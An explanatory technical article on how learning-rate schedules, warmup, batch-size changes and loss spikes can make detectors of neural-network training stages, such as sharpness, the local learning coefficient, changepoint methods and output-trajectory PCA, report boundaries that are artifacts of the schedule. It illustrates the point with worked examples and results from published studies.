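# Learning-rate changes and loss spikes as confounders when detecting stages of neural network training

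## Stage detectors, learning-rate schedules and why their timing can coincide

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. At each training step, the training program computes the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts a small batch of examples. An optimizer then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss. A run takes anywhere from a few hundred steps to several million. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run. Most research on how networks learn involves measuring something in each checkpoint and plotting it against the step number.

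Plots of a training run often look as if training came in stages. A small language model may spend its first few hundred steps learning which word fragments tend to follow which, and only later learn to copy a phrase from earlier in the same text. A stage boundary is a time when the kind of computation the network performs changes, and a detector is any procedure that takes a training run and proposes a list of boundaries. Researchers want good detectors partly for safety reasons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a capability that appears over a short stretch of training is hard to forecast from earlier checkpoints.

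The learning rate, written η, scales each update of the weights, and engineers rarely hold it fixed during a run. When η changes, the weights move differently, so curves computed from the weights can bend whether or not the network has just learned anything.

### Learning-rate schedules

A schedule is the rule that sets the learning rate η at each step. Five kinds are common, and we can compare them using a hypothetical run of 10,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.001.

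Linear warmup raises η by equal amounts at each step from near zero to its peak, because large gradients at the start of training can otherwise make the run unstable. With 500 steps of warmup and a peak of 0.001, η is 0.0005 at step 250. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1–5% of all steps as the typical warmup length for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad corpus, and 3–10% for the shorter fine-tuning that follows. The experiments in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) instead use warmup for 20% of each run, because warmups of 1–5% left the loss curves too noisy to compare.

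Cosine decay usually starts when warmup ends and lowers η along half a cosine wave. For a final rate of zero, the formula in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reduces to the peak rate times ½(1 + cos πs), where s is the fraction of the decay completed. In the imaginary run, η is about 0.00085 a quarter of the way through the decay, 0.0005 halfway and 0.00015 at three quarters.

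Step decay holds η constant between cuts at preset steps. One version in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) keeps η at its peak for the first 80% of the run, at the peak divided by √10 for the next 10%, and at a tenth of the peak for the last 10%. In a 10,000-step run with a peak of 0.001, η would drop to about 0.00032 at step 8,000 and to 0.0001 at step 9,000.

A one-cycle schedule raises and then lowers the learning rate once over nearly the whole run. For example, the rate might rise linearly from 0.0001 to 0.001 over the first 4,500 steps, return to 0.0001 by step 9,000 and fall to nearly zero over the last 1,000 steps.

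Warmup-stable-decay puts a long constant stretch between a warmup and a short final decay. If the decay takes the last 15% of the run, η stays at 0.001 from step 500 to step 8,500 and then falls linearly, passing 0.0005 at step 9,250. Mainstream language-model projects have recently adopted this schedule, according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), and their constant stretch can last weeks or months. Engineers can also try several decays from the end of that stretch, an advantage *WSM* (2025) mentions, so such runs are convenient for comparison experiments.

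A schedule event is a step at which η, or the rate at which it changes, shifts by design. The imaginary run has these:

| Schedule | Schedule events (step) | What happens to η |
|---|---|---|
| Linear warmup, then constant | 500 | stops rising |
| Linear warmup, then cosine decay | 500 | stops rising and begins a very slow fall |
| Step decay | 8,000 and 9,000 | drops each time to about 32% of its previous value |
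| One-cycle | 4,500 and 9,000 | turns from rising to falling, then falls at a different pace |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 500 and 8,500 | stops rising, then begins to fall |

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the training loss that usually reverses. Spikes do not follow a schedule, but they can disturb the same curves.

### Four families of detector

Changepoint methods look for times at which a series, such as the loss, changes its level, slope or variance. A common algorithm cuts the series into segments, choosing the cuts that minimize the sum of each value's squared distance from its segment's mean, plus a penalty for every cut. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies this method to a series of checkpoints. Suppose six checkpoints have losses of 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2. Treating them as one segment with mean 3 gives a total of 6, while cutting in the middle gives a total equal to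 the penalty, so the algorithm reports a boundary whenever the penalty is below 6. The calculation does not depend on why the loss fell. Barez and colleagues regard the overall loss curve as the crudest instrument because most transitions are too small to show in it, so researchers also run changepoint methods on other series. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested three standard methods on every available signal from networks whose representations were known to deteriorate. Even the best combinations of method and signal, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the training data) of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines, and they also raised alarms in some runs without a decline.

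Hessian statistics describe the curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, measures the steepest curvature. For a loss of 50a² + b² with weights a and b, the second derivatives are 100 and 2, so the sharpness is 100. Sharpness can jump at a transition. In one task in *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), it is about 2.8 while the loss is on a plateau, then spikes to between 30 and 80 at the transition. But sharpness also depends on the learning rate η. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) lists, among the published evidence for two phases of training, a pattern in which sharpness first grows and then fluctuates around a threshold. Under gradient descent, that threshold is about 2/η. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer* likewise describes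 the main effect of learning-rate warmup as a gradual lowering of sharpness.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate the loss surface is around the current weights, that is, how much room there is to change the weights while the loss stays nearly the same. Its definition concerns volume. Take all the weight settings near the current ones whose loss is higher by less than a small amount ε, and call the volume they fill V(ε). As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and the LLC is the exponent λ that sets how fast:

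V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent λ in cε^λ, the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is within ε of its lowest value (up to a logarithmic factor). For the bowl a² + b², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1 and halving ε halves the volume. For the flatter a⁴ + b⁴, λ is ½, and halving ε still leaves 71% of the volume. A lower LLC therefore means more degeneracy. Steepening the bowl to 50a² + b² changes c but leaves λ at 1, so the LLC as defined does not depend on this curvature, which sharpness measures. Researchers, however, work with an estimate of the LLC, which they get by running noisy updates around each checkpoint.

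In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the LLC to detect stages in the training of a language transformer with about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the LLC curve and placed a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of the step number was zero or nearly zero. This gave five stages, ending at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500, 17,000 and 50,000. Four more runs, each with a different random start and data order, gave the same first four stages. They note that the boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for "nearly zero" and whether the slope is against time or log time.

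Principal component analysis (PCA) of output trajectories tracks the network's outputs on fixed inputs rather than its weights. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) gave every checkpoint the same 512 input sequences and joined its 16 predictions for each sequence into one row of 8,192 numbers. They stacked the rows of all checkpoints, from many models, into a matrix. PCA finds the few directions along which the rows vary most, and projecting each row onto those directions turns a run into a curve in two or three dimensions. A sudden turn in such a curve, called a cusp, can count as a candidate boundary between stages. Carroll and colleagues warn that PCA of a time series needs care. Even a random walk, which has no stages, yields smooth and regular-looking curves under PCA.

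### Why agreement counts as evidence

None of the four detectors measures the network's computation directly, so researchers look for detectors that agree. Hoogland and colleagues used geometric features of the output trajectory, such as cusps, to corroborate their LLC boundaries. In the language model, these features fell at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. In a second transformer, trained on regression problems, the match was looser, with features at steps 2,500, 34,500 and 106,100 against boundaries at 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000. They also tested what each network could do before and after each boundary, which is stronger evidence than the match in timing. Hessian statistics missed three of the four boundaries in the regression run, which the team attributed to the statistics being dominated by the directions of steepest curvature. That explanation may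 be right, but if any disagreement can be blamed on a limitation of one detector, agreement can settle the question only when it is unlikely to happen by accident.

Epidemiologists often have to infer causes without experiments. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* sets out their rule that results from different approaches support a causal claim when the main sources of bias in those approaches differ and are unrelated. *Triangulation in biomedical research*, a commentary on Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith's *Evidence triangulation in health research* (2025), warns that methods can agree because they share a bias, for example when they all draw on one data source that records the outcome wrongly.

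*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) relies more heavily than most papers on agreement between different statistics. Hong and Hong trained a character-level transformer with 3.6 million parameters on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, then generated 30,000 characters of text from each checkpoint and computed statistics of the words. One statistic, the index of dispersion, is the variance of the number of correct words per 21-word window divided by the mean. It is 1 if correct words turn up at random and lower if they come at regular intervals. Another, the KL divergence, measures how far the distribution of these counts is from the random (Poisson) one. Both curves have a cusp between epochs 230 and 250. Around the same time, the average length of correct words rises from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of distinct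 incorrect words peaks. Hong and Hong reason that statistics measuring different properties would not jump together if the jump were an artifact of one metric, and they conclude that the network reorganized.

This is a fair reply to critics who hold that all-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look sudden, but it is much weaker against a cause that all the statistics share. They all come from the same generated text, and by default Hong and Hong produced that text by always taking the most probable next character, which can turn a gradual shift in probabilities into an abrupt change of wording. They also come from the same training runs. If the learning rate η changed near epoch 240, all the curves could bend there. Averaging over five seeds, as Hong and Hong did, would not reveal this, because runs that share a schedule change learning rate at the same step.

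Hong and Hong name no optimizer, learning rate or schedule, so the event can't be checked against the schedule. They also place it at "epochs" 230–250 in some passages and "steps" 230–250 in others. The difference matters because 250 updates into a small run is soon after many warmups end, while 250 passes through the corpus would be thousands of updates. Two observations support their account. The training and validation losses stay smooth, which makes a large loss spike unlikely, and the text changes in substance, with "you", "the" and "and" among the most frequent outputs by step 350. The network very probably learned to form words in that period, but it is unknown whether the schedule determined the timing.

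### Shared confounders, and three cases to keep apart

A shared confounder is an event that moves several detectors at once, making them agree even when there is no stage boundary. Schedule events are obvious candidates because the learning rate η affects every update of every weight. Warmup also ends early in training, when networks learn their simplest regularities. In a run of 50,000 steps, a warmup of typical length would end between steps 500 and 2,500, and the first stage that Hoogland and colleagues found in their 50,000-step run ended at step 900.

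The choice of checkpoints can make timings appear to match more closely than they do. *The Ignition Index* (2026) uses 19 checkpoints from Pythia, a family of public language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Eleven come from the first 512 of 143,000 steps, followed by steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then increasingly wide gaps. A warmup of 1% would end at step 1,430, between two checkpoints, so two detectors that both reacted to it could easily report the same step. Such logarithmic spacing does not guarantee agreement, though. A changepoint algorithm in *The Ignition Index* marked step 256 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and nothing in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Yet *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) interprets a jump in a different statistic, across 19 checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, as a phase transition.

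When a detector fires near a schedule event or a spike, three explanations are possible.

A learning-rate change may affect a stage detector without starting a new stage of training. In *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training*, Ding (2026) fitted a law that predicts how much a network's weights grow from how predictable its training text is. After a warmup of about 200 steps, the law explains 91–99% of the variation between runs at each step up to step 8,000, except at about step 250, where the figure falls to 52% before recovering. Ding attributes the dip to the steep rise in the learning rate when the text had barely begun to influence the weights. The quick recovery supports that explanation, although a run with a longer warmup would have tested it better. An automatic detector based on the quality of the fit could well have reported a stage boundary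 at the dip.

A learning-rate change may instead cause a real change in the network, or determine when it happens. In the January 2026 blog post *Emergence of Induction Head Depends on Learning Rate Schedule*, Qu and Liu trained a two-layer transformer on web text and looked for induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. None formed at three constant learning rates from 0.00006 to 0.006. They did form with a 100-step warmup to 0.0006, and changing the length of the warmup changed how fast they formed. A detector that fired in such a run would correctly identify a boundary, but the timing would reflect the schedule as much as the data.

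The network may also have changed independently of the schedule, at a moment that happened to lie near an event. Suppose the imaginary run picks up a new skill at step 480, just before its warmup ends at step 500. If the skill still appears at about step 480 when the warmup is extended to step 1,000, the schedule did not determine its timing. If the skill now appears near step 1,000, the schedule set the time. If the skill stays near step 480 but the detectors' signal moves to step 1,000, the signal was following η. Curves from a single run cannot separate these outcomes, which is one reason the recipe for abrupt events in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) ends with a test by intervention.

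## How the learning rate limits curvature, from warmup to decay

Of the four detectors, Hessian statistics are most directly tied to the schedule. Each learning rate η sets a maximum curvature at which gradient descent stays stable. Networks tend to train at that limit, so when the schedule changes η, the measured sharpness usually changes too.

### The 2/η limit

Suppose a network had a single weight x and the loss ½ax². The second derivative is a, so a is the sharpness, and the minimum lies at zero. The gradient is ax, and one step of gradient descent takes x to x − ηax. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the minimum by a fixed factor:

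x_new = (1 − ηa) · x_old

On a quadratic loss with curvature a, each step of gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηa. With η = 0.01 and a = 50, this factor is ½ and the weight moves steadily towards the minimum. At a = 150 the factor is −½, so the weight overshoots and lands on the other side at half the distance, but it still converges. At a = 200 the factor is −1, and the weight alternates between two points. At a = 210 the factor is −1.1, so the distance grows by 10% each step, and after 50 steps it is 117 times what it was at the start. The weight diverges when a exceeds 2/η, because the factor is then below −1.

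Near any point, the loss of a network with many weights is roughly quadratic, and movement along each eigenvector of the Hessian follows the one-weight rule with the matching eigenvalue in place of a. The direction with the largest eigenvalue becomes unstable first, so the limit applies to that eigenvalue, which is the sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a loss whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the limit is 22.2, and gradient descent converges in both directions. At η = 0.11 the limit is 18.2, and gradient descent diverges along the steep direction while still converging along the shallow one. Momentum, which carries a fraction β of each update into the next, in its common form raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for the typical β of 0.9.

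### Why the sharpness climbs to the limit and stays there

Cohen and colleagues found that networks come near this limit, which the derivation alone does not imply. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photos, and computed each gradient over all the images at once (full-batch training). With η at 2/600, the sharpness rose through almost the whole run but never reached the limit of 600. They named this tendency to rise progressive sharpening. In a larger image network that they trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

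With η at 0.01, the sharpness of the small network reached the limit of 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing amplitude. The oscillation was at first too small to affect the loss, but about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The loss then resumed its fall, unevenly, instead of diverging as classical theory would predict, while the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above it. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability and saw it across architectures and learning rates. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the momentum limit.

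The oscillation itself keeps the sharpness from rising further. Let S be the sharpness and x the distance of the weights from the valley floor along the steepest direction. The oscillation adds about ½Sx² to the loss, and gradient descent can reduce that term by moving the other weights to where S is lower. Ordinary learning meanwhile pushes S up. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extend an earlier analysis of this tug-of-war, in which the expected change in S per step is

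η(α − ½κx²)

Here α is the strength of progressive sharpening and κ measures how strongly the oscillation reduces sharpness. If S exceeds 2/η, x grows until the second term exceeds the first and S falls. If S drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and sharpening resumes. The two terms balance when x² = 2α/κ. A sharpness of 200 in such a run therefore reflects the learning rate far more than anything the network has learned.

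### Following the limit through a schedule

Suppose the earlier 10,000-step run uses plain gradient descent and a warmup that raises η from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 500 steps. The curvature limit falls from 200 to 20, but most of the drop comes early. At step 250, η is 0.055 and the limit is already down to 36. The limit is falling very slowly by the time warmup ends and the decline stops.

| Schedule event | Limit 2/η | Sharpness of a run at the edge |
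|---|---|---|
| Warmup, η from 0.01 to 0.1 | falls from 200 to 20 | steep fall that flattens out |
| End of warmup, then constant η | stays at 20 | flat line near 20 |
| Cosine decay to zero | 20.5 after a tenth of the decay, 40 halfway, 817 at nine tenths | almost flat, then an ever steeper climb |
| Tenfold step decay | jumps from 20 to 200 | steady climb that starts at the cut |

Lowering the limit quickly forces the sharpness down, because the weights are unstable until it falls. Raising the limit only allows the sharpness to rise, at a rate that depends on progressive sharpening. Cohen and colleagues showed this by cutting η from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000 of a run at the edge of stability. The limit jumped to 300 at once, and the sharpness immediately began to climb, stopping only when it reached the new limit. A cut also slows the climb, because α is multiplied by η in the formula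 above. A network that gains 2 units of sharpness per step at η = 0.1 would gain about 0.2 per step at η = 0.01, and would take about 900 steps to climb from 20 to 200.

The boundary's location depends on the kind of change a detector measures. If the sharpness follows the limit exactly through the warmup and η then stays constant, a changepoint algorithm that fits one shift in level would place the boundary at about step 120, well before the warmup ends. Applied to the logarithm of the sharpness, the same algorithm would place it near step 240. A detector of slope changes may place it at step 500. All three dates are artifacts of the warmup and would roughly double if the warmup were twice as long. After a tenfold learning-rate cut at step 8,000 and the 900-step climb that follows, a slope detector would place boundaries at steps 8,000 and 8,900, and a level detector would place one near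 step 8,400. Cosine decay has no such abrupt change in slope, so the boundary would fall wherever the detector's threshold was crossed, most likely late in the run.

Dividing the sharpness by 2/η, where η is the learning rate, removes most of the learning rate's effect from the plot. For a run at the edge of stability, the ratio stays near 1 through warmup and slow decay. After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, it drops to about 0.1 and then gradually recovers.

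The Hessian trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, responds more weakly than the sharpness. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026) note in *Beyond Quadratic Loss* that Hessians of neural networks usually have a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones. The learning rate directly limits only the large ones. For example, with one eigenvalue of 200 and a thousand of 0.1, warmup to η = 0.1 cuts the sharpness by 90%, but the trace falls only from 300 to 120 if the small eigenvalues don't change. With ten thousand small eigenvalues, it falls from 1,200 to 1,020. When sharpness and trace both bend at a schedule event, their agreement adds little evidence for a stage boundary, because the same eigenvalue may cause both bends.

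### Experiments on warmup

Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, varied the warmup length and the target learning rate separately and found that warmup does more than reduce sharpness. They first trained small fully connected networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with warmups of 1, 64, 256 and 1,024 steps, measuring the sharpness during training. The outcome depended on where the network started.

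Some networks start in a flat region and sharpen by themselves. During warmup, the rising η lowers the limit while the sharpness grows towards it. In an experiment by Kalra and Barkeshli, the run hit the limit even though the target learning rate was only half of what the initial sharpness allowed. It stayed there for the rest of the warmup in a continuous series of small catapults (overshoots that lower the curvature). A longer warmup gave the sharpness more time to grow, so the run reached the limit at a lower learning rate, but the catapults were milder.

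Other networks start in a steep region and flatten on their own during early training. The target learning rate in this experiment was 16 times what the initial sharpness allowed. With a 64-step warmup, η passed the limit within the first 10 steps, the loss shot up and the sharpness dropped abruptly. One or more isolated catapults followed, rather than a continuous series. With a one-step warmup, training diverged. With longer warmups, the sharpness had already fallen considerably by the time η reached the limit, so the catapults came later and were smaller. In this sharpness-reduction regime, a fall in sharpness can look like an effect of warmup even though much of it would have happened at a constant, small η.

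Kalra and Barkeshli then trained larger image networks for 100,000 steps with warmups of 1 to 4,096 steps. Networks that started in a steep region and used a squared-error loss could train at a learning rate of at most 0.032 after a one-step warmup, and reached 63.2% test accuracy. After a 4,096-step warmup, they could train at 4.1 and reached 92.1%. The longest warmup gave only 64.2% at a learning rate of 0.032, so nearly all the gain came from the higher learning rate that warmup made possible. When the initial weights were scaled so that the same architecture started in a flat region, it reached 92.7% without a real warmup, compared with 93.7% for the best combination. Because warmup's effect depends on the starting point, two runs with the same schedule can show quite different sharpness curves during warmup.

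Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, look at the size of the updates instead of the curvature. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model for 5,000 steps with AdamW, a version of Adam. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Runs without warmup made faster progress at first, then fell behind and never caught up. Each update is the learning rate η times a vector u, and they argue that warmup helps because u is too large early in training.

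Part of the excess comes from a correction that Adam applies to its momentum in the first steps. For random gradients and the usual settings, the correction makes the first update 4.4 times its normal size, and the excess shrinks to about 13% by step 20. A detector could therefore pick up a short transient even in a run at a constant η. Kosson and colleagues removed this excess by modifying the optimizer to control the length of every update, but warmup still helped. They next controlled the angle by which each neuron's weights turned, and warmup's benefit shrank further but did not vanish. The remaining factor was the change in the neurons' outputs. Early in training the gradients of different examples point in similar directions, so an update of a given size changes the outputs more than it does later.

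When Kosson and colleagues scaled the updates to allow for this alignment, warmup no longer helped, although the final loss was slightly worse. When they controlled the angle and raised momentum to 0.98, the runs without warmup did best. These are small experiments on essentially one model, and they still recommend a short warmup. Their result fits with Kalra and Barkeshli's despite the different vocabulary, since a large step and a steep direction produce the same overshoot. It also makes stages harder to detect, because the effective size of a step can change when η does not.

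### Small batches lower the plateau

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small batch of examples, settles at a sharpness below 2/η. Liao and colleagues tested this with η at 0.01, where 2/η is 200. The sharpness of a fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images levelled off at 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. The gap was much larger for a convolutional network, whose sharpness was about 202 with full batches and 131 with batches of 50.

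Their explanation extends the earlier tug-of-war. Batch noise keeps kicking the weights along the steepest direction, so the oscillation would grow without end at S = 2/η. To hold it steady, each step has to shrink the existing oscillation by as much as the noise adds. That requires S to sit below the limit by about

ησ²κ / 4α

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction. The variance is inversely proportional to the batch size, so the gap should be too. Across five batch sizes from 50 to 1,000, Liao and colleagues found a power law with an exponent of −1.27, where the theory gives −1.

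In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) had found that Batch Sharpness settles at 2/η under SGD. Batch Sharpness is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. It reached 2/η whatever the batch size, and the ordinary sharpness stopped rising at the same time, at a lower level. They found no consistent power law relating the gap between the ordinary sharpness and 2/η to the batch size, and they argue that any formula of that kind misses how the level depends on the path training took. Liao and colleagues' formula assumes that α, κ and the curvature stay constant for a while, so it may well describe the plateau of one constant-η run, but it is a poor guide to what happens after a schedule event.

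Andreyev and Beneventano tested such events by changing η or the batch size mid-run. Raising η caused a spike, and the ordinary sharpness fell even though it had been below both the old limit and the new one. Lowering η restarted progressive sharpening, but the ordinary sharpness ended lower than it would have if the whole run had used the smaller η, so two runs with the same final learning rate can plateau at different sharpness levels. Similarly, reducing the batch size caused a catapult, and increasing it restarted sharpening. An engineer who increases the batch size during training therefore creates an event that does not appear in a plot of the learning rate. These experiments used plain SGD on image classification, so it is unclear how far the details carry over to language models.

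### Adam has its own limit

Language models usually train with Adam, and for Adam the relevant matrix is the preconditioned Hessian: the Hessian after the same weight-by-weight rescaling that Adam applies to its updates. Its largest eigenvalue, the preconditioned sharpness, has the limit

2(1 + β₁) / (η(1 − β₁))

where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. For the usual β₁ of 0.9 the limit is 38/η, or 38,000 at η = 0.001. The raw sharpness has no such relation to η. When Kalra and Barkeshli trained small networks with full-batch Adam, the raw sharpness stayed in the tens or below, about a hundredth of the limit that would apply to gradient descent with momentum. Catapults occurred when the preconditioned sharpness crossed its own limit. That quantity started out between 100,000 and a million because some gradients were almost zero at the start, and dividing by tiny numbers makes the curvature look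 enormous. Its early fall is partly a result of Adam collecting better estimates of gradient size.

Curvature also follows the learning-rate schedule in language-model training. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style transformers on web text with AdamW and a warmup-stable-decay schedule. At each of three learning rates, warmup pushed the preconditioned sharpness down, the constant phase held it at the limit, and the decay let it rise again. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, also lowers the limit, but negligibly at ordinary settings.

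Computing Hessian eigenvalues for a large model takes a lot of computation, so Kalra and colleagues also used a substitute they call critical sharpness. It is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss, and finding it takes five or six evaluations of the loss. They computed it for the published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter language model. It fell rapidly early on, then rose for the rest of training. They present this as the first evidence of progressive sharpening at that scale. But OLMo-2 had a 2,000-step warmup followed by a long cosine decay, over which the limit rises roughly fivefold, and they expected the increase for that reason. When η is falling, a rising curve is not enough to tell whether the network is sharpening or its limit is loosening. A detector that put a boundary at the minimum of the curve would probably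 have found the end of warmup.

*Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Fong and Yang, 2026) shows that Adam can approach its stability limit even when the Hessian of the loss is constant. The paper analyses a quadratic loss that curves in only one direction. Adam has a feedback that gradient descent lacks. If Adam's steps are too large, the weights overshoot, the gradients grow, Adam divides by larger numbers, and the preconditioned sharpness falls. If the steps are small, the gradients shrink, Adam divides by smaller numbers, and the preconditioned sharpness rises.

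A tenfold cut in η during such a run raises the limit tenfold, and the preconditioned sharpness then rises toward the new limit as Adam's running average of squared gradients decays. To reach it, the average has to fall by a factor of 100. If new gradients are negligible and the average keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, as it does by default, this takes about 4,600 steps. A plot would show a long, smooth rise in "curvature" even though the loss surface had not changed.

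Fong and Yang also found that the preconditioned sharpness can be far above its limit, because a steep direction counts towards it even if the weights hardly move that way. The active curvature, which is the preconditioned curvature along the gradient, stays near the limit. This held whenever training was at the edge of stability in their experiments with image networks, recurrent networks and a medium-sized GPT-2. The preconditioned sharpness exceeded its limit most with little or no momentum. So a preconditioned sharpness above 38/η does not by itself mean that the optimizer is unstable or that something has changed in the network.

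### When the sharpness does not follow the schedule

Moving the limit should not affect a network whose sharpness is well below it. In Cohen and colleagues' run at η = 2/600, for example, sharpness never reached the limit, so cutting η further would only have raised the limit. Very wide networks, shallow networks and networks trained on easy tasks also sharpen less, so they may never reach it. However, learning rates low enough to keep a network below the limit are usually too small to be practical. On one task in the same study, such a rate needed 3,700 steps where a higher one needed 1,000.

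Sharpness can also fall because of the loss function. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the network gives to the right answer. For two classes, its curvature with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), which shrinks as the network grows confident, from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.001 at 0.999. Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness drop at the end of training for this reason. Tang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the whole Hessian shrinks towards zero as every prediction approaches certainty. A late fall in sharpness at a constant η can therefore come from growing confidence alone, and sharpness can fall during a late cosine decay even though the decay raises the limit on sharpness. Tang and colleagues add that the flat area around such a minimum can be about as narrow as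 one Adam update, with the loss rising steeply on either side, so low sharpness does not guarantee that the next step is safe.

The scale of the weights can also change the curvature by itself. Many networks normalize their internal signals, so doubling certain weights leaves the outputs unchanged but, as Kosson and colleagues point out, divides the curvature along those weights by four. Weight decay gradually pulls such weights towards a size that depends on the learning rate, so a scheduled change in the learning rate can make the Hessian drift slowly long after η has stopped changing, without a corresponding change in what the network computes.

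## Why the loss and the output trajectory bend when the learning rate changes

The sharpness follows the learning-rate schedule because training at a learning rate η is stable only up to a curvature of 2/η. The training loss also follows the schedule, even in a run that stays far below that limit, because small batches give noisy gradients. The noise makes the weights jitter around the bottom of a valley in the loss surface instead of settling there, and the size of the jitter depends on η.

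### The excess loss of noisy descent

Take a single weight x and the loss ½hx², where h is the curvature and the minimum lies at zero. Each batch gives the true gradient hx plus a random error ξ with mean zero and variance σ². One step of SGD takes the weight to

x_new = (1 − ηh)x − ηξ

Let V be the average of x² once the run has settled. Each step multiplies V by (1 − ηh)², and the noise adds η²σ². These effects balance when V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ², which gives V = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)). The average loss is ½hV, so

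excess loss = ησ² / (2(2 − ηh))

In a network with many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian adds a term of this form. With h = 1 and σ² = 1, the excess loss is about 0.026 at η = 0.1 and 0.0025 at η = 0.01. A tenfold step decay therefore removes about nine tenths of the excess loss, even though the minimum has not moved.

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) derives the same variance for Gaussian noise, and *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that the noise need not be Gaussian, as long as its covariance is finite and steady. The result does depend on how the noise added at each step scales with η. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) finds an excess loss of ω²/(2η(2 − ηh)) when each step adds noise of variance ω² directly to the weight. For SGD, ω² is η²σ², which gives the formula above. If ω² stayed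 fixed instead, cutting η would raise the loss.

The formula implies that the contribution from the steepest directions shrinks the most when η falls. At η = 0.1 the limit on curvature is 20, and a direction with h = 19 contributes 0.5, about 19 times as much as one with h = 1. After η is cut to 0.01, the two directions contribute almost the same amount, 0.0028 and 0.0025.

The drop also takes time. After the cut, the gap to the new level shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηh)² per step. For h = 1 and η = 0.01, half of the gap is gone after 35 steps and 99% after 230. For h = 0.01 and the same η, closing half of the gap takes about 3,500 steps. A loss curve can therefore fall suddenly and then decline slowly, which looks like a quick discovery followed by refinement, even if the valley floor has not moved.

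The formula describes real networks only roughly. The curvature h rises after a learning-rate cut, σ² changes too, and Tang and colleagues found that the region where a quadratic fits the loss can be as narrow as one Adam update. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

### Drops in the loss when decay begins

Warmup-stable-decay training is useful for studying this effect because it holds η constant for a long time and then lowers it. In *MiniCPM*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) trained a 36-million-parameter language model at a constant η and started decays from three different checkpoints. Each time, the loss fell steeply once the decay began, so the schedule determined when the drop happened. The loss ended at or below the level that a cosine schedule reached. A decay over 10% of the training tokens was enough, while one over 2.5% was not.

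Hu and colleagues also measured how far the weights of a 2.4-billion-parameter model moved between checkpoints. Before the learning-rate decay, the weights moved a lot and the loss barely fell. During the decay, the weights moved less and the loss fell faster, as one would expect if much of the earlier movement was jitter. In a smaller run, whose decay began at step 8,000, the gradients shrank, successive gradients began to point in similar directions, and the curvature along the path rose roughly tenfold. A detector run on any of these series could report a boundary at step 8,000.

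The full MiniCPM runs are harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues also mixed higher-quality instruction data into the training text when the decay began, so the drop in loss may partly reflect the new data. The 1.2-billion-parameter model's loss had already dropped once, when they doubled the batch size from 2 to 4 million tokens. The formula predicts such a drop, because doubling the batch size halves σ², which halves the excess loss, just as halving a small η would.

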